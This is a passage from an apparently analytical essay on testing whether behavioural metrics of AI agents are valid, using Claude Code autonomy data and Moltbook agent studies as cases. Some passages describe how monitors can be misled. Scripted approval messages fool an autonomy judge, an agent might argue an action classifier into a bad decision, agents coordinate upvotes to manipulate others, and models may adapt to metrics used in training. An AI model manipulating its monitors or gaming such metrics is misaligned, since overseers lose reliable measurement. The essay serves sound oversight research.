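With truthful openings, the gap is 5.4 − 4.0 = 1.4 points. Changing only the opening adds 0.3 points, so expectation accounts for that part of the gap. The remaining 1.1 points come from the rest of the transcript, which may still contain other clues about the group as well as evidence of autonomy.

The obvious remedy is to hide the clues from the judge. In Bloom, the judge could not see the instructions that distinguished one model from the other. For deployed agents, a company can remove model names, account types, job titles and timestamps before the judge reads anything. Style is harder to hide, and removing the user's messages may not be enough. Anthropic found that the education level of Claude's replies tends to match that of the user's input, so the replies alone could reveal something about the user.

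To check whether the concealment worked, the company can ask the judge to guess which group each edited transcript came from. If its guesses are no better than chance, the judge's expectations probably don't explain the separation. Better guesses are harder to interpret, because the judge may have found a leftover clue, or it may have recognised real autonomy and inferred from it that the agent was probably unattended.

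Expectation is a particular concern when a model rates the work of its own family. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above.

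Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to measure Claude's contribution. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks. Claude therefore helped measure its own contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-made work.

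The index could be wrong even if the model does not favour its own family. The distinction between levels 3 and 4 depends on how closely a person directed the work. If an engineer gave that direction in conversation and Claude wrote up the result, the written record would make Claude look more independent than it was. Claude may also write more of the records as it does more of the work, which would increase this error over time.

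Only a large error could account for the whole result. Suppose that in August 90% of all work was at level 3 or above, and Claude truly led only 1% of all work. To report 26%, the instrument would have to rate 25 / 89, or about 28%, of the level-3 work one level too high. Either this error rate or the share of level-3 work would also have to have been much lower in February. A real increase seems more likely than an error of that size, but a smaller error could easily make the 26% figure too high.

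TecnoAndroid reports a check against a basket of tasks from January 2026, which found no increase in entirely new kinds of task done by people. This addresses the possibility that people had moved to new work that the index left out, but it doesn't test whether the levels are right. To test the levels, Anthropic could ask the engineers responsible for a few hundred randomly chosen tasks how closely they had directed Claude, since they know things that the records omit. To check the trend, it could have one fixed version of the rater score February's and August's records in random order with the dates removed. Swapping the names of Claude and the engineer in some records would show how much the rater's scores depend on who is named as doing the work.

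Outsiders may be able to run such checks. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its systems and data, partly so that they can monitor metrics like these. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows the value and limits of such access. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, and even evaluators with good access may not be able to tell what the evidence means.

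### Negative control groups

The remedies so far try to prevent a nuisance from affecting the comparison. A tester can instead measure its effect and subtract it. This requires negative control groups, which differ on the suspected nuisance but should not differ on the construct.

Suppose the company thinks that its judge gives higher autonomy scores to longer transcripts. Some customers have switched on verbose logging, which copies the full output of every tool into the transcript but does not change what the agent does. The company compares supervised sessions with and without verbose logging, and chooses them so that the difference in length is the same as between its scheduled and supervised sessions. Autonomy should not differ between the two control groups, so Δ is zero for them and the gap formula gives

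test gap = λΔ + γ

control gap = γ

test gap − control gap = λΔ

If the test gap is 1.5 points and the control gap is 0.6, the company attributes 0.9 points to autonomy. A control gap near zero would mean that length does not explain the test gap.

The subtraction also adds uncertainty. If each gap has a standard error of 0.14 and the two comparisons use different sessions, the standard error of the result is √(0.14² + 0.14²) = 0.20, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.3. The metric passed before the subtraction, when the interval for the test gap was 1.22 to 1.78, but the result is now inconclusive because the interval includes the company's minimum of 1.0. The company should plan for more sessions if it intends to use a control.

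Subtracting leaves exactly λΔ only when the nuisance adds the same γ to both comparisons, the control groups are equal on the construct, and nothing else separates the test groups. The next table shows what is left when one of these conditions fails. Δc is the difference in the construct between the control groups, and γ₂ is the effect of a second nuisance.

| Situation | Test gap | Control gap | What subtraction leaves |
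|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | λΔ + γ | γ | λΔ |
| The nuisance has half the effect in the control groups | λΔ + γ | γ/2 | λΔ + γ/2 |
| The control groups differ on the construct | λΔ + γ | λΔc + γ | λ(Δ − Δc) |
| The test groups also differ on a second nuisance | λΔ + γ + γ₂ | γ | λΔ + γ₂ |

If the difference in length is half as large between the control groups, the company could correct for it by doubling the score gap between those groups. This works only if each additional thousand words raises the score by the same amount, which often isn't the case. A judge's scores might rise over the first few thousand words and then level off. Scores near the top of a ten-point scale also have less room to rise, so length could have a smaller effect on scheduled sessions than on the supervised sessions the company used as a control.

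Control groups that differ on the construct are a harder problem, because the company can't measure autonomy directly to check for a difference. Customers might switch on verbose logging because they want to watch the agent closely, and the agent may have less autonomy in those sessions. Δc would then be negative. If λΔc is −0.3 points and length adds 0.6, the control gap is only 0.3, and the company would attribute 1.2 points to autonomy instead of the correct 0.9. It could avoid this error by switching on verbose logging for randomly chosen sessions.

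Verbose logging also does not reproduce the format difference between scheduled and supervised sessions, so any effect of format remains in the result as γ₂. To control for format, the company would need another condition, such as supervised sessions that open with a machine-written template.

A control for Anthropic's expertise rating could use people who work in two languages. Someone doing the same kind of task knows as much about accounting in English as in Portuguese, so if the model rates their expertise lower in one language, it is responding to fluency. Subtracting this gap could correct a comparison between groups whose fluency differs by a similar amount. It would not remove the effect of requests for tests on the rating, because people presumably ask for tests about equally often in both languages. That effect would still look like a difference in expertise.

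## When the monitored system shapes the groups

Matching, separate records and negative controls all work best when the groups exist independently of the monitored system. Often the groups are endogenous, meaning that the system partly determines their membership. For example, a coding agent that frustrates its users affects which of them stay long enough to count as experienced, and a company that blocks accounts based on a risk score affects which accounts remain in its risky group.

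A nuisance such as session length adds to γ in the gap formula, λΔ + γ. When the monitored system shapes the groups, it can also change Δ, the real difference between them, in a direction the tester did not predict. A perfect metric then fails the test because it measures Δ correctly.

### Who stays

Suppose a company has a metric of how carefully people use its agent. It expects practice to make people more careful, so it predicts that experienced users will score higher than new ones. Of 1,000 new users, half have a real carefulness of 6 and half have a real carefulness of 4, for an average of 5.0. Assume that the metric measures carefulness perfectly and that nobody's carefulness ever changes. The result then depends only on who leaves:

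| | Careful users who stay | Careless users who stay | Average carefulness of those who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful users stay more often | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 5.5 |
| Careless users stay more often | 100 of 500 (20%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 4.5 |

If careful users stay more often, the metric passes even though the company was wrong about the effect of practice, while a perfect metric fails if careless users stay more often. Both patterns are plausible, since careful users might stay because they get better results or leave because they notice more of the agent's mistakes. Drop-out can also hide learning. If everyone who stays becomes 0.3 points more careful, their average rises only from 4.5 to 4.8, so experienced users still score below new ones despite improving.

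Elwert and Winship (2014), in *Endogenous Selection Bias*, use causal graphs to describe this kind of problem as conditioning on a collider. A collider is a variable that two others influence, and conditioning on it here means looking only at the users who stayed. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, argue that selection, including when people drop out of a study over time, can distort the relationships between variables as well as averages. They observe that researchers often expect it to distort only averages.

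For example, suppose that carefulness is unrelated to task difficulty among 1,000 new users, with 250 people in each combination of careful or careless and easy or hard tasks. Careless people with hard tasks get such poor results that only 20% of them stay, while 80% of everyone else stays. Among the users who stay, half of those with easy tasks are careful (200 of 400), compared with 80% of those with hard tasks (200 of 250). A metric that responded only to task difficulty would have a correlation of about 0.30 with real carefulness among these users, and zero among new ones. A tester who checked the metric only on users who had stayed could mistake it for a weak measure of carefulness, even with ground truth.

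### Labels that the system helps to write

A system's strengths can also determine how its users are classified. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent. An automated classifier labelled each request as software development, other work or personal use. Each user then received the label most common among their requests over 30 days.

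Suppose an accountant finds that Codex writes good scripts and poor memos. She will probably send it more scripts, and the classifier may then label her a developer. If OpenAI tested a success metric by predicting that developers succeed more often than other users, the prediction could come true because success had led users to be labelled developers. Unlike criterion contamination, this can happen even when the label and the score come from separate records.

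Johnston and colleagues compared the labels with the job titles of a small sample of employees. The classifier put over 90% of engineers in the developer group and over 90% of sales staff in the general knowledge work group. Job titles are a good check because using Codex rarely changes them. But engineers and salespeople are easy to tell apart, and OpenAI's employees are unusually familiar with Codex.

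The study's growth figures begin in August 2025, but the researchers labelled each user from requests made in the 30 days before 11 June 2026. People who tried Codex in August and stopped by the spring had no recent requests to classify. If the researchers left them out, the figures exaggerate growth. For example, if 100 analysts used Codex in August, 60 later left, and 2,000 analysts used it in June, the true growth is 20-fold but the figures would show 50-fold. Part of any difference in growth between developers and other users could then come from different drop-out rates.

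### Acting on the score

Monitoring usually leads to action, and the action changes the groups. Suppose a monitor measures the share of an account's sessions that break the company's rules. The company tests it on 100 accounts that payment records mark as risky. Sixty of them break the rules in 10% of sessions and 40 in 2%, so the average is 6.8%, compared with 1% for other accounts. The company then blocks 50 of the 60 worst accounts, which leaves ten at 10% and 40 at 2%, and the group's average falls to 3.6%.

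The gap between risky and ordinary accounts has fallen from 5.8 points to 2.6, although the monitor is exactly as accurate as before, so anyone who repeated the known-groups test might wrongly conclude that the monitor was deteriorating. The fall is a good sign, because blocking 50 risky accounts at random would have left the expected average of the rest at 6.8%. This reasoning requires a separate check on violations, such as people reviewing a sample of sessions, because removing the highest scores lowers the average score even if the scores are pure noise.

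Perdomo and colleagues called this kind of feedback performative prediction in 2020. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) describes the field as the study of learning problems in which deploying a model changes the distribution of the data. Some predictions bring about what they predict, while others prevent it. In an example from *Performative Prediction* (2023), traffic forecasts can prevent jams because drivers avoid the roads where jams are predicted. People may also make a prediction specifically to prevent the outcome, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition early enough to stop it.

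The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that this feedback made economic forecasting impossible, because people would react to any authoritative forecast. *Performative Prediction* recounts a reply by three later scholars, who argued that a forecast can equal the outcome it causes, as long as outcomes vary continuously with forecasts. To see how this works for a monitor, suppose that reviewers spend more time on accounts with worse forecasts, and that each point of forecast lowers the violation rate by half a point. For an account that would break the rules in 10% of sessions if left alone,

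violation rate = 10 − 0.5 × forecast

A forecast of 10% produces a rate of 5%. If the company retrains its model on that result and forecasts 5%, reviewers relax and the rate rises to 7.5%. Further rounds give 6.25% and 6.9%, and the rate settles at 6.7%, where it matches the forecast. An account that would break the rules in 2% of sessions without monitoring settles at 1.3%. The final forecasts are accurate for both accounts, but monitoring has narrowed the difference between them from 8 points to about 5.3.

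Accurate forecasts of monitored behaviour are a poor guide to what accounts would do without monitoring. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) uses "performative bias" to mean the distortion that earlier predictions introduce into retraining data. It suggests interpreting such predictions, such as warnings about intensive care patients, as estimates of the risk that would exist without the system.

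Blocking an account also hides what its owner would have done next. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A court, for example, learns whether a defendant would commit a crime on bail only if the judge grants bail. Their remedy, contraction, relies on some decision-makers being stricter than others. Suppose a company randomly assigns 100 flagged accounts to each reviewer. A lenient reviewer leaves 90 open and a strict one leaves 60. The tester takes the lenient reviewer's 90 open accounts, removes the 30 with the highest scores on the metric, and compares the violation rate of the remaining 60 with that of the strict reviewer's 60. If the lenient reviewer's remaining accounts have the lower rate, the metric was better than the strict reviewer at selecting accounts to block.

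Contraction provides no information about the ten accounts that even the lenient reviewer blocked. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard statistical corrections for sample selection often fail in such cases, even when the data include every factor behind the decisions. If every reviewer blocks all accounts of a certain type, there are no open accounts of that type from which to estimate their behaviour.

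### Influence between groups

Popularity can be a misleading label for quality because people copy each other. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested how much this matters on a news site where users vote on comments. According to MIT News, they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. Aral explained that without random manipulation, it is hard to know whether a comment has a high score because it is good or because early votes attracted more.

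Seeing a positive rating made users 32% more likely to rate a comment positively, and comments given an artificial positive vote ended with ratings 25% higher on average. Users tended to correct artificial negative votes. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the effect as path dependence, meaning that a comment's final rating depends on its early history.

Suppose a tester validates a quality metric by predicting that highly rated comments will score above poorly rated ones. Some comments are in the high group only because of a lucky early vote, which shrinks the gap a good metric would show between the groups. Since users corrected undeserved negative votes but built on undeserved positive ones, the high group probably contains more misplaced comments than the low group. If the early vote also attracted admiring replies, a metric that counts those replies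 could separate the groups well even if it did not track quality. Karma, the vote score that users earn on some social networks, has the same weaknesses when the users are AI agents.

Agents that work together can also change each other's behaviour. An unattended coding agent might find a note that its user's colleague left in a shared file, telling agents to ask before deleting anything, and start asking. Suppose unattended agents have an average real autonomy of 6 and supervised agents 4, and contact moves each group a fifth of the way towards the other. The averages become 5.6 and 4.4, so the real difference falls from 2.0 to 1.2. Detecting this smaller difference would require a more sensitive metric or a larger sample. If agents instead copy only others in their own group, small initial differences could grow.

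### Adapting to the metric

Once people know that a number has consequences, some will try to change it. Computer scientists study this as strategic classification, which *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* lists as a special case of performative prediction. Suppose customers learn that a high autonomy score leads to a review, and some add a script that posts "Looks good, continue" to the transcript every few minutes. The model judge classifies these messages as human supervision and lowers the score, even though no person is supervising.

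If unattended sessions average 5.5 and supervised ones 4.0, the gap is 1.5 points. If 60% of the unattended sessions now include the script, and it lowers their scores by 2 points, the unattended average falls to 4.3 and the gap to 0.3, although the real difference in autonomy has not changed. The adaptation has made γ negative, and a known-groups test run before the script appeared would not reveal this.

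Agents can adapt as well, particularly if a developer uses the metric in training. One defence is to score only the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether Claude's actions may go ahead. Anthropic removes Claude's own messages from the classifier's input, so that Claude's arguments can't lead it to a bad decision, and also removes tool results. As a result, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up or invented the name of a job it is trying to cancel. This defence also doesn't address users who adapt, since the classifier still reads their messages.

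### Experience and autonomy in Claude Code

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without manual approval, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. Interruptions also increase, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

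A team could use this comparison of new and experienced users as a known-groups test, on the assumption that people give an agent more autonomy as they get used to it. The auto-approval rate would pass, but the interruption rate would fail if the team had predicted that people who trust the agent interrupt it less. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic offered it after seeing the results. The size of the change is also open to interpretation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes experienced users as not intervening much more often, although the interruption rate nearly doubled.

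Anthropic favours learning as the explanation for the increase in auto-approval. The increase is gradual, which it takes to suggest that trust accumulates steadily. But the shape of the curve does little to separate learning from other explanations, because users also drop out gradually, and the average would also rise gradually if many people each changed a setting once, at different times.

Drop-out matters here because only heavy users could reach 750 sessions. Anthropic's study, published on 18 February 2026, included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Auto-approval may also be a cause of experience as well as a result of it, because someone who doesn't have to approve every command can run more sessions in a day and reach 750 sooner.

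The product's default setting is a third possible explanation for the rise. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. Suppose that 40% of users would have liked auto-approval from the first day, but only half of them found the setting within their first few sessions. The auto-approval rate would rise from 20% to 40% as the others found it, even if nobody's trust in Claude increased. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may reflect users configuring the product to match their preferences.

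The default could affect interruptions too, because a user who rejects an action at the approval prompt has less need to interrupt. A simple calculation shows how large this effect would have to be. Let a be the interruption rate with manual approval and b the rate with auto-approval, and suppose that neither rate changes with experience. If the shares of sessions also apply to turns, then

0.8a + 0.2b = 5%

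0.6a + 0.4b = 9%

The solution is a = 1% and b = 21%. For the switch to auto-approval to explain the whole increase, people would have to interrupt 21 times as often when they use it. That seems high, so some of the increase probably has other causes. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Publishing interruption rates for each setting would show how much the setting matters.

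Changes in who uses the product also affect the study's other metrics. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and Anthropic suspects this is partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. If the number of turns also doubled and the new users had no very long ones, the longest 0.1% of all turns would be the longest 0.2% of existing users' turns. The 99.9th percentile would then fall to the existing users' old 99.8th percentile, even if they worked as before.

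Anthropic's own employees are less likely than other users to stop using Claude Code when it annoys them, so drop-out is less of a worry. Between August and December, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But Anthropic's models and products also changed over those months, so the fall does not show that experience alone made them intervene less.

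### A new default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated classifier reviews actions in this mode and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so users no longer have to approve each one. Users who had chosen another default might see one prompt asking whether to switch, and nothing changed for those with a pinned default.

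Comparisons by experience from before and after this date do not measure the same thing. Suppose a company counts auto mode as auto-approval. If 85% of new users keep the default, and half of the experienced users who previously approved actions by hand decide to switch, the figures become:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20% | 40% |
| After the change | 85% | 70% |

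The order of the groups has reversed without any change in trust, and the label now means something different. Before August, users had to choose to turn on auto-approval, so having it on was evidence about them. Now many people have it on because they never changed the setting, while those who still approve actions by hand have often chosen to and may be unusually cautious.

Identical settings can have different effects depending on the mode. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting Claude run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code in practice. Manual mode applies these broad rules, but auto mode ignores them. A tester who classified users by their saved rules would therefore put people with very different levels of oversight in the same group.

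Approval prompts can also turn a supervised session into an unsupervised one. Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. They blocked it only 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about damage, but the decline suggests that the label "supervised" becomes less accurate as a session goes on. In real use, people approve 97% of permission prompts, although most of these probably deserve approval.

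Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands, this comparison does not depend on who chose which mode. Anthropic's evidence from real sessions is weaker. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had mostly chosen their own mode, and flagging may be a collider, affected by both the mode and the harm. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained such harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be exactly 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. The difference would come entirely from extra flags on harmless auto-mode sessions. Anthropic could rule this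 out by reporting harm as a share of all sessions in each mode.

### Fixing labels early and randomising

The simplest remedy is to record the label before the person has used the system. A company could ask people at sign-up how much programming experience they have, then compare the scores of their first sessions. The agent's behaviour would not yet have affected their answers or which people were included. However, the labels go out of date, and the test covers only early use. If the company scores later sessions under the same labels, drop-out becomes a problem again, because it can score only the people who still use the system.

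Random assignment gives more control. A company can randomly assign new customers a default permission mode and test whether its autonomy metric responds. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, recommend similar experiments for automated decision systems, because a deployed prediction changes what decision-makers do. They also describe a trial that randomised caseworkers' access to a tool for recommending employment programmes, but the caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations. If customers similarly switch the mode back, the groups will barely differ, and the company will learn little about the metric from a failed test.

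Schneider (2020) warns that randomisation cannot overcome collider bias in most cases. Suppose the company randomly assigns two groups of 1,000 users, each with an average carefulness of 5.0, to different defaults. With manual approval, 60% of careful users and 20% of careless users stay. With auto mode, 40% of each type stay. The users who stay average 5.5 with manual approval and 5.0 with auto mode, although neither default changed anyone's carefulness. The company should therefore compare everyone it assigned, using sessions from before people started to leave.

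For a monitor that leads to blocking, the equivalent experiment is to leave open a random sample of the accounts that would have been blocked. If the company left open ten of the 50 accounts it had planned to block, and each ran 100 sessions a month, it would learn how those accounts behaved but would allow about 100 violations a month. That may be acceptable for spam but not for stolen passwords. When users or agents influence each other, the company should also randomise whole teams, which gives it fewer independent units and wider confidence intervals.

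### Staged roll-outs and outside shocks

Companies often release changes in stages for practical reasons, and testers can take advantage of this. Anthropic left auto mode optional at first for Enterprise customers and for people using Claude Code through cloud platforms. Suppose that average autonomy scores rose from 4.0 to 5.0 on the plans with the new default, and from 4.2 to 4.5 on the Enterprise plan. Subtracting the Enterprise change removes influences common to both, such as a new model:

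(5.0 − 4.0) − (4.5 − 4.2) = 0.7 points

If the new default moved half of the sessions into auto mode, the effect per moved session is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 points. This assumes that scores on the different plans would otherwise have changed equally, and that the new default affected scores only by changing the mode. Neither assumption is certain. Enterprise customers' work may differ in its tasks and seasonal patterns. A week before the switch, Anthropic also stopped charging for the classifier on the plans that got the new default, which could have encouraged longer jobs.

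Outside shocks, such as an outage or a new law, can work the same way if they change the groups for reasons unrelated to the users' behaviour. Using them takes little effort, but other changes usually happen at the same time. Liu and colleagues describe how New Jersey decided in 2017 to use algorithmic risk assessments in choosing whether to jail defendants before trial. Pretrial detention has since fallen by 67%, but they caution that the successes of such tools are difficult to separate from the effects of broader reforms in how prosecutors work.

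### Following the same accounts

A company that keeps old records can often test for drop-out without an experiment. In the example of 1,000 users, the 400 who stayed when careful users had the advantage averaged 5.5. Records of their first sessions would show the same average, so none of the difference comes from learning. Anthropic could run the same check on the people who reached 750 sessions. If they used auto-approval in about 40% of their first 50 sessions, they did not change, whereas a rate of 20% would mean that they did.

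Following the same accounts over time would not reveal why their behaviour changed. People might have come to trust Claude, discovered the setting or started harder projects. The effect of experience is also hard to separate from the passage of time. If the company measures experience in weeks since sign-up, the sign-up date plus experience equals the current date, so no dataset can separate steady trends in all three without a further assumption. The results also describe only the people who stayed, who may have learned more than those who left would have.

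Weighting can sometimes correct for the missing users. The company weights each remaining user by 1 divided by their probability of staying. The 300 careful users then count as 300 / 0.6 = 500 and the 100 careless ones as 100 / 0.2 = 500, which restores the original average of 5.0. But these probabilities depend on carefulness, which the company cannot observe, so it would have to estimate them from facts such as country and plan. Breen and Ermisch, in *Using inverse probability weighting to address post-outcome collider bias*, identify when weighting removes or reduces this kind of bias.

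### How strong the feedback would have to be

When none of these remedies is available, a tester can still calculate how much feedback it would take to explain the result. The most cautious approach is to assume nothing about the people who left. If 400 users remain with an average score of 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, and 600 have left, the average for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 2.8 to 8.2, which is too wide a range to be useful.

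It is more informative to calculate how much the drop-out rates must differ. Suppose that no individual Claude Code user's behaviour changes, and that auto-approval rises from 20% to 40% only because some users are more likely than others to reach 750 sessions. The required difference is smallest if each user either always or never auto-approves. The odds of auto-approval are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 among new users and 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67 among experienced ones, so users who always auto-approve must be 0.67 / 0.25, or about 2.7, times as likely to reach 750 sessions as those who never do. If users' auto-approval rates instead range only from 10% to 60%, the ratio must be 6.

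The same calculation for interruptions gives a minimum ratio of about 1.9, but only if some people interrupt every turn and others never do. If people's interruption rates range from 2% to 12% of turns, the ratio must be about 5.4. Drop-out alone is therefore a less convincing explanation for the rise in interruptions than for the rise in auto-approval.

A ratio of 2.7 is not implausible when reaching the group takes five sessions a day, so the published figures do not rule out drop-out as the explanation for auto-approval. Anthropic could narrow the range by checking how often people who auto-approved in their early sessions went on to reach 750. If no kind of user were more than 1.5 times as likely to get there as any other, drop-out could raise the rate from 20% to at most

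(1.5 × 0.20) / (1.5 × 0.20 + 0.80) = 27%

At least 13 of the 20 percentage points would then have to come from individual users changing their behaviour, though some may have changed because they found the setting as well as because they learned to trust the agent.

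## A worked case on a social network of AI agents

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. As on Reddit, agents post in topic communities, comment, vote on each other's posts and earn karma. A typical agent runs on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes it at intervals to check the site. The agent's owner sets its personality, interests and posting rules in files that outsiders cannot read.

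Within days, agents appeared to found a religion and publish manifestos against humanity. It was unclear whether this was the agents' own idea or their owners had told them to do it. The construct here is human direction, the degree to which a person decided what an agent posted. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) uses 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents from the site's first 12 days, about half of everything posted. It argues that nobody can tell from such records whether a person directed a particular post, so it compares groups of agents instead.

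### Why no ground truth exists

Zerhoudi and colleagues conjecture that for any post an agent wrote unprompted, an owner could have written a private instruction that produced the same post, for example to write about a certain topic in the style of a certain community at around a certain time. An observer who sees only the post's text, timing, community, votes and replies couldn't tell which had happened. In practice, instructions range from "be helpful" to exact wording and a posting time, but if observers can't tell these extremes apart, they can't make finer distinctions either.

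Any post could have been written on an owner's instructions, but some posts are more doubtful than others. Few owners would bother to dictate a dull reply about databases, for example. To estimate the probability that a given post was directed, researchers would need to know how often directed and undirected posts look like it, and they cannot learn this from the posts alone. Suppose a quarter of all posts advertise something. People might direct all of those advertisements and nothing else. Or they might direct half of all posts, with advertisements making up a quarter of both the directed and the undirected ones. Counting more posts would measure the overall share of advertisements more precisely, but it would not help researchers choose between these explanations.

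Zerhoudi and colleagues allow for one kind of partial evidence, the speed of an agent's response to a news event. If the agent responds faster than a person could write and send an instruction, it more probably acted alone, but a slow response is uninformative. Even a fast response only rules out instructions written after the event, since an owner could have told the agent beforehand to post about any earthquake.

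Some posts may not have come from the agent or its owner. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that security researchers found an exposed database containing 1.5 million of the site's authentication tokens. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) says journalists found that the flaw let people post as any agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people getting past the site's checks to run spam campaigns. An owner's account of what the agent did would therefore be good but imperfect evidence.

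### How the study grouped the agents

Zerhoudi and colleagues reasoned that groups of agents might still differ if visible facts about an account, such as verification, were related to how owners ran their agents. They gave each agent a score made up of five signals:

| Signal | Weight | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified email | 25% | The owner |
| Owner linkage (proof that an outside account, such as one on X, owns the agent) | 25% | The owner |
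| Karma | 20% | Other agents, through votes |
| Ratio of followers to accounts followed | 15% | Other agents and the agent itself |
| Ratio of comments to posts | 15% | The agent itself |

They called the top 40% of agents the high-validation group and the bottom 40% the low-validation group, with about 18,750 agents in each. Leaving out the middle fifth inflates the effect sizes somewhat. The groups differed on four measures of behaviour:

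| Measure | High validation | Low validation | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot ratio | 0.178 | 0.524 | −0.72 |
| Entropy across communities (how evenly an agent spreads its posts) | 0.740 | 0.241 | 0.67 |
| Burstiness of posting times | −0.024 | −0.329 | 0.88 |
| Consistency of style | 0.430 | 0.548 | −0.55 |

Zerhoudi and colleagues take this to mean that high-validation agents are more engaged, participate more broadly, post more spontaneously and write with more variety. These agents also received more upvotes (2.71 against 1.73 on average), started deeper discussions (mean reply depth 1.11 against 0.92) and took part in more communities (2.31 against 1.15).

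With groups this large, chance is not a plausible explanation. Zerhoudi and colleagues appeal to Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. For a share measured on n independent agents,

chance of an error of at least ε ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

With n = 18,750 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.047, so the study can measure a share of agents to within one percentage point at roughly 95% confidence. But this precision applies only to the agents' behaviour, so even an exact count of those that post once would not show how many had instructions to do so.

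### Whether the labels are independent of the behaviour

Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is meaningful only if the signals they used for grouping are independent of the behaviour they measured. Their concern must be criterion contamination, where the measured behaviour helps define the groups, because groups formed from statistically independent signals would behave identically. They say that no behavioural measure went into the labels, and they offer upvotes, reply depth and number of communities as outcomes not used to form the groups.

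The ratio of comments to posts measures behaviour, however, and an owner's private instructions can change it. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes instructions for a cautious Moltbook agent to prefer commenting to starting threads and to do nothing when in doubt. Following these instructions would probably raise an agent's ratio, and therefore its validation score.

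The site's rules also affect the ratio. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Moltbook's first 40 days by an overlapping team, examined limits that the site imposed on new agents on 8 February. Average posts on an agent's first day barely changed, from 3.78 to 3.57, but total actions fell from 32.91 to 3.96. If all the other actions were comments, new agents went from 7.7 comments per post to 0.1. The limits began on the last day that the original study covered, so they can hardly have affected its results. But anyone who repeated the grouping a month later would have given agents lower scores partly because they joined after the limits began.

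Karma overlaps with the upvote outcome. If agents earn karma from upvotes, a group chosen partly for high karma will tend to have more upvotes regardless of its other traits. The overlap may be incomplete. *Form Without Function* found that the agent with the most karma had 235,000 points but only four posts, and concluded that the site had allocated some karma from outside. It also found a correlation of only 0.05 between karma and activity. But a few very large values can hide a relationship among ordinary agents, and in the same data the posting agent's karma was the best predictor of whether a post got any response.

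Upvotes are also weak evidence of quality. In *Form Without Function*, their correlation with post length was 0.06, and their only sizeable correlation was with the number of comments, at 0.32. The researchers attribute the correlation with comments to visibility, since posts with early upvotes appear higher in the feed and attract more comments. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) describes agents that coordinate their upvotes to manipulate what others see. Upvotes may also change what agents write. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents moved towards content that won upvotes, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that feedback produced no meaningful adaptation.

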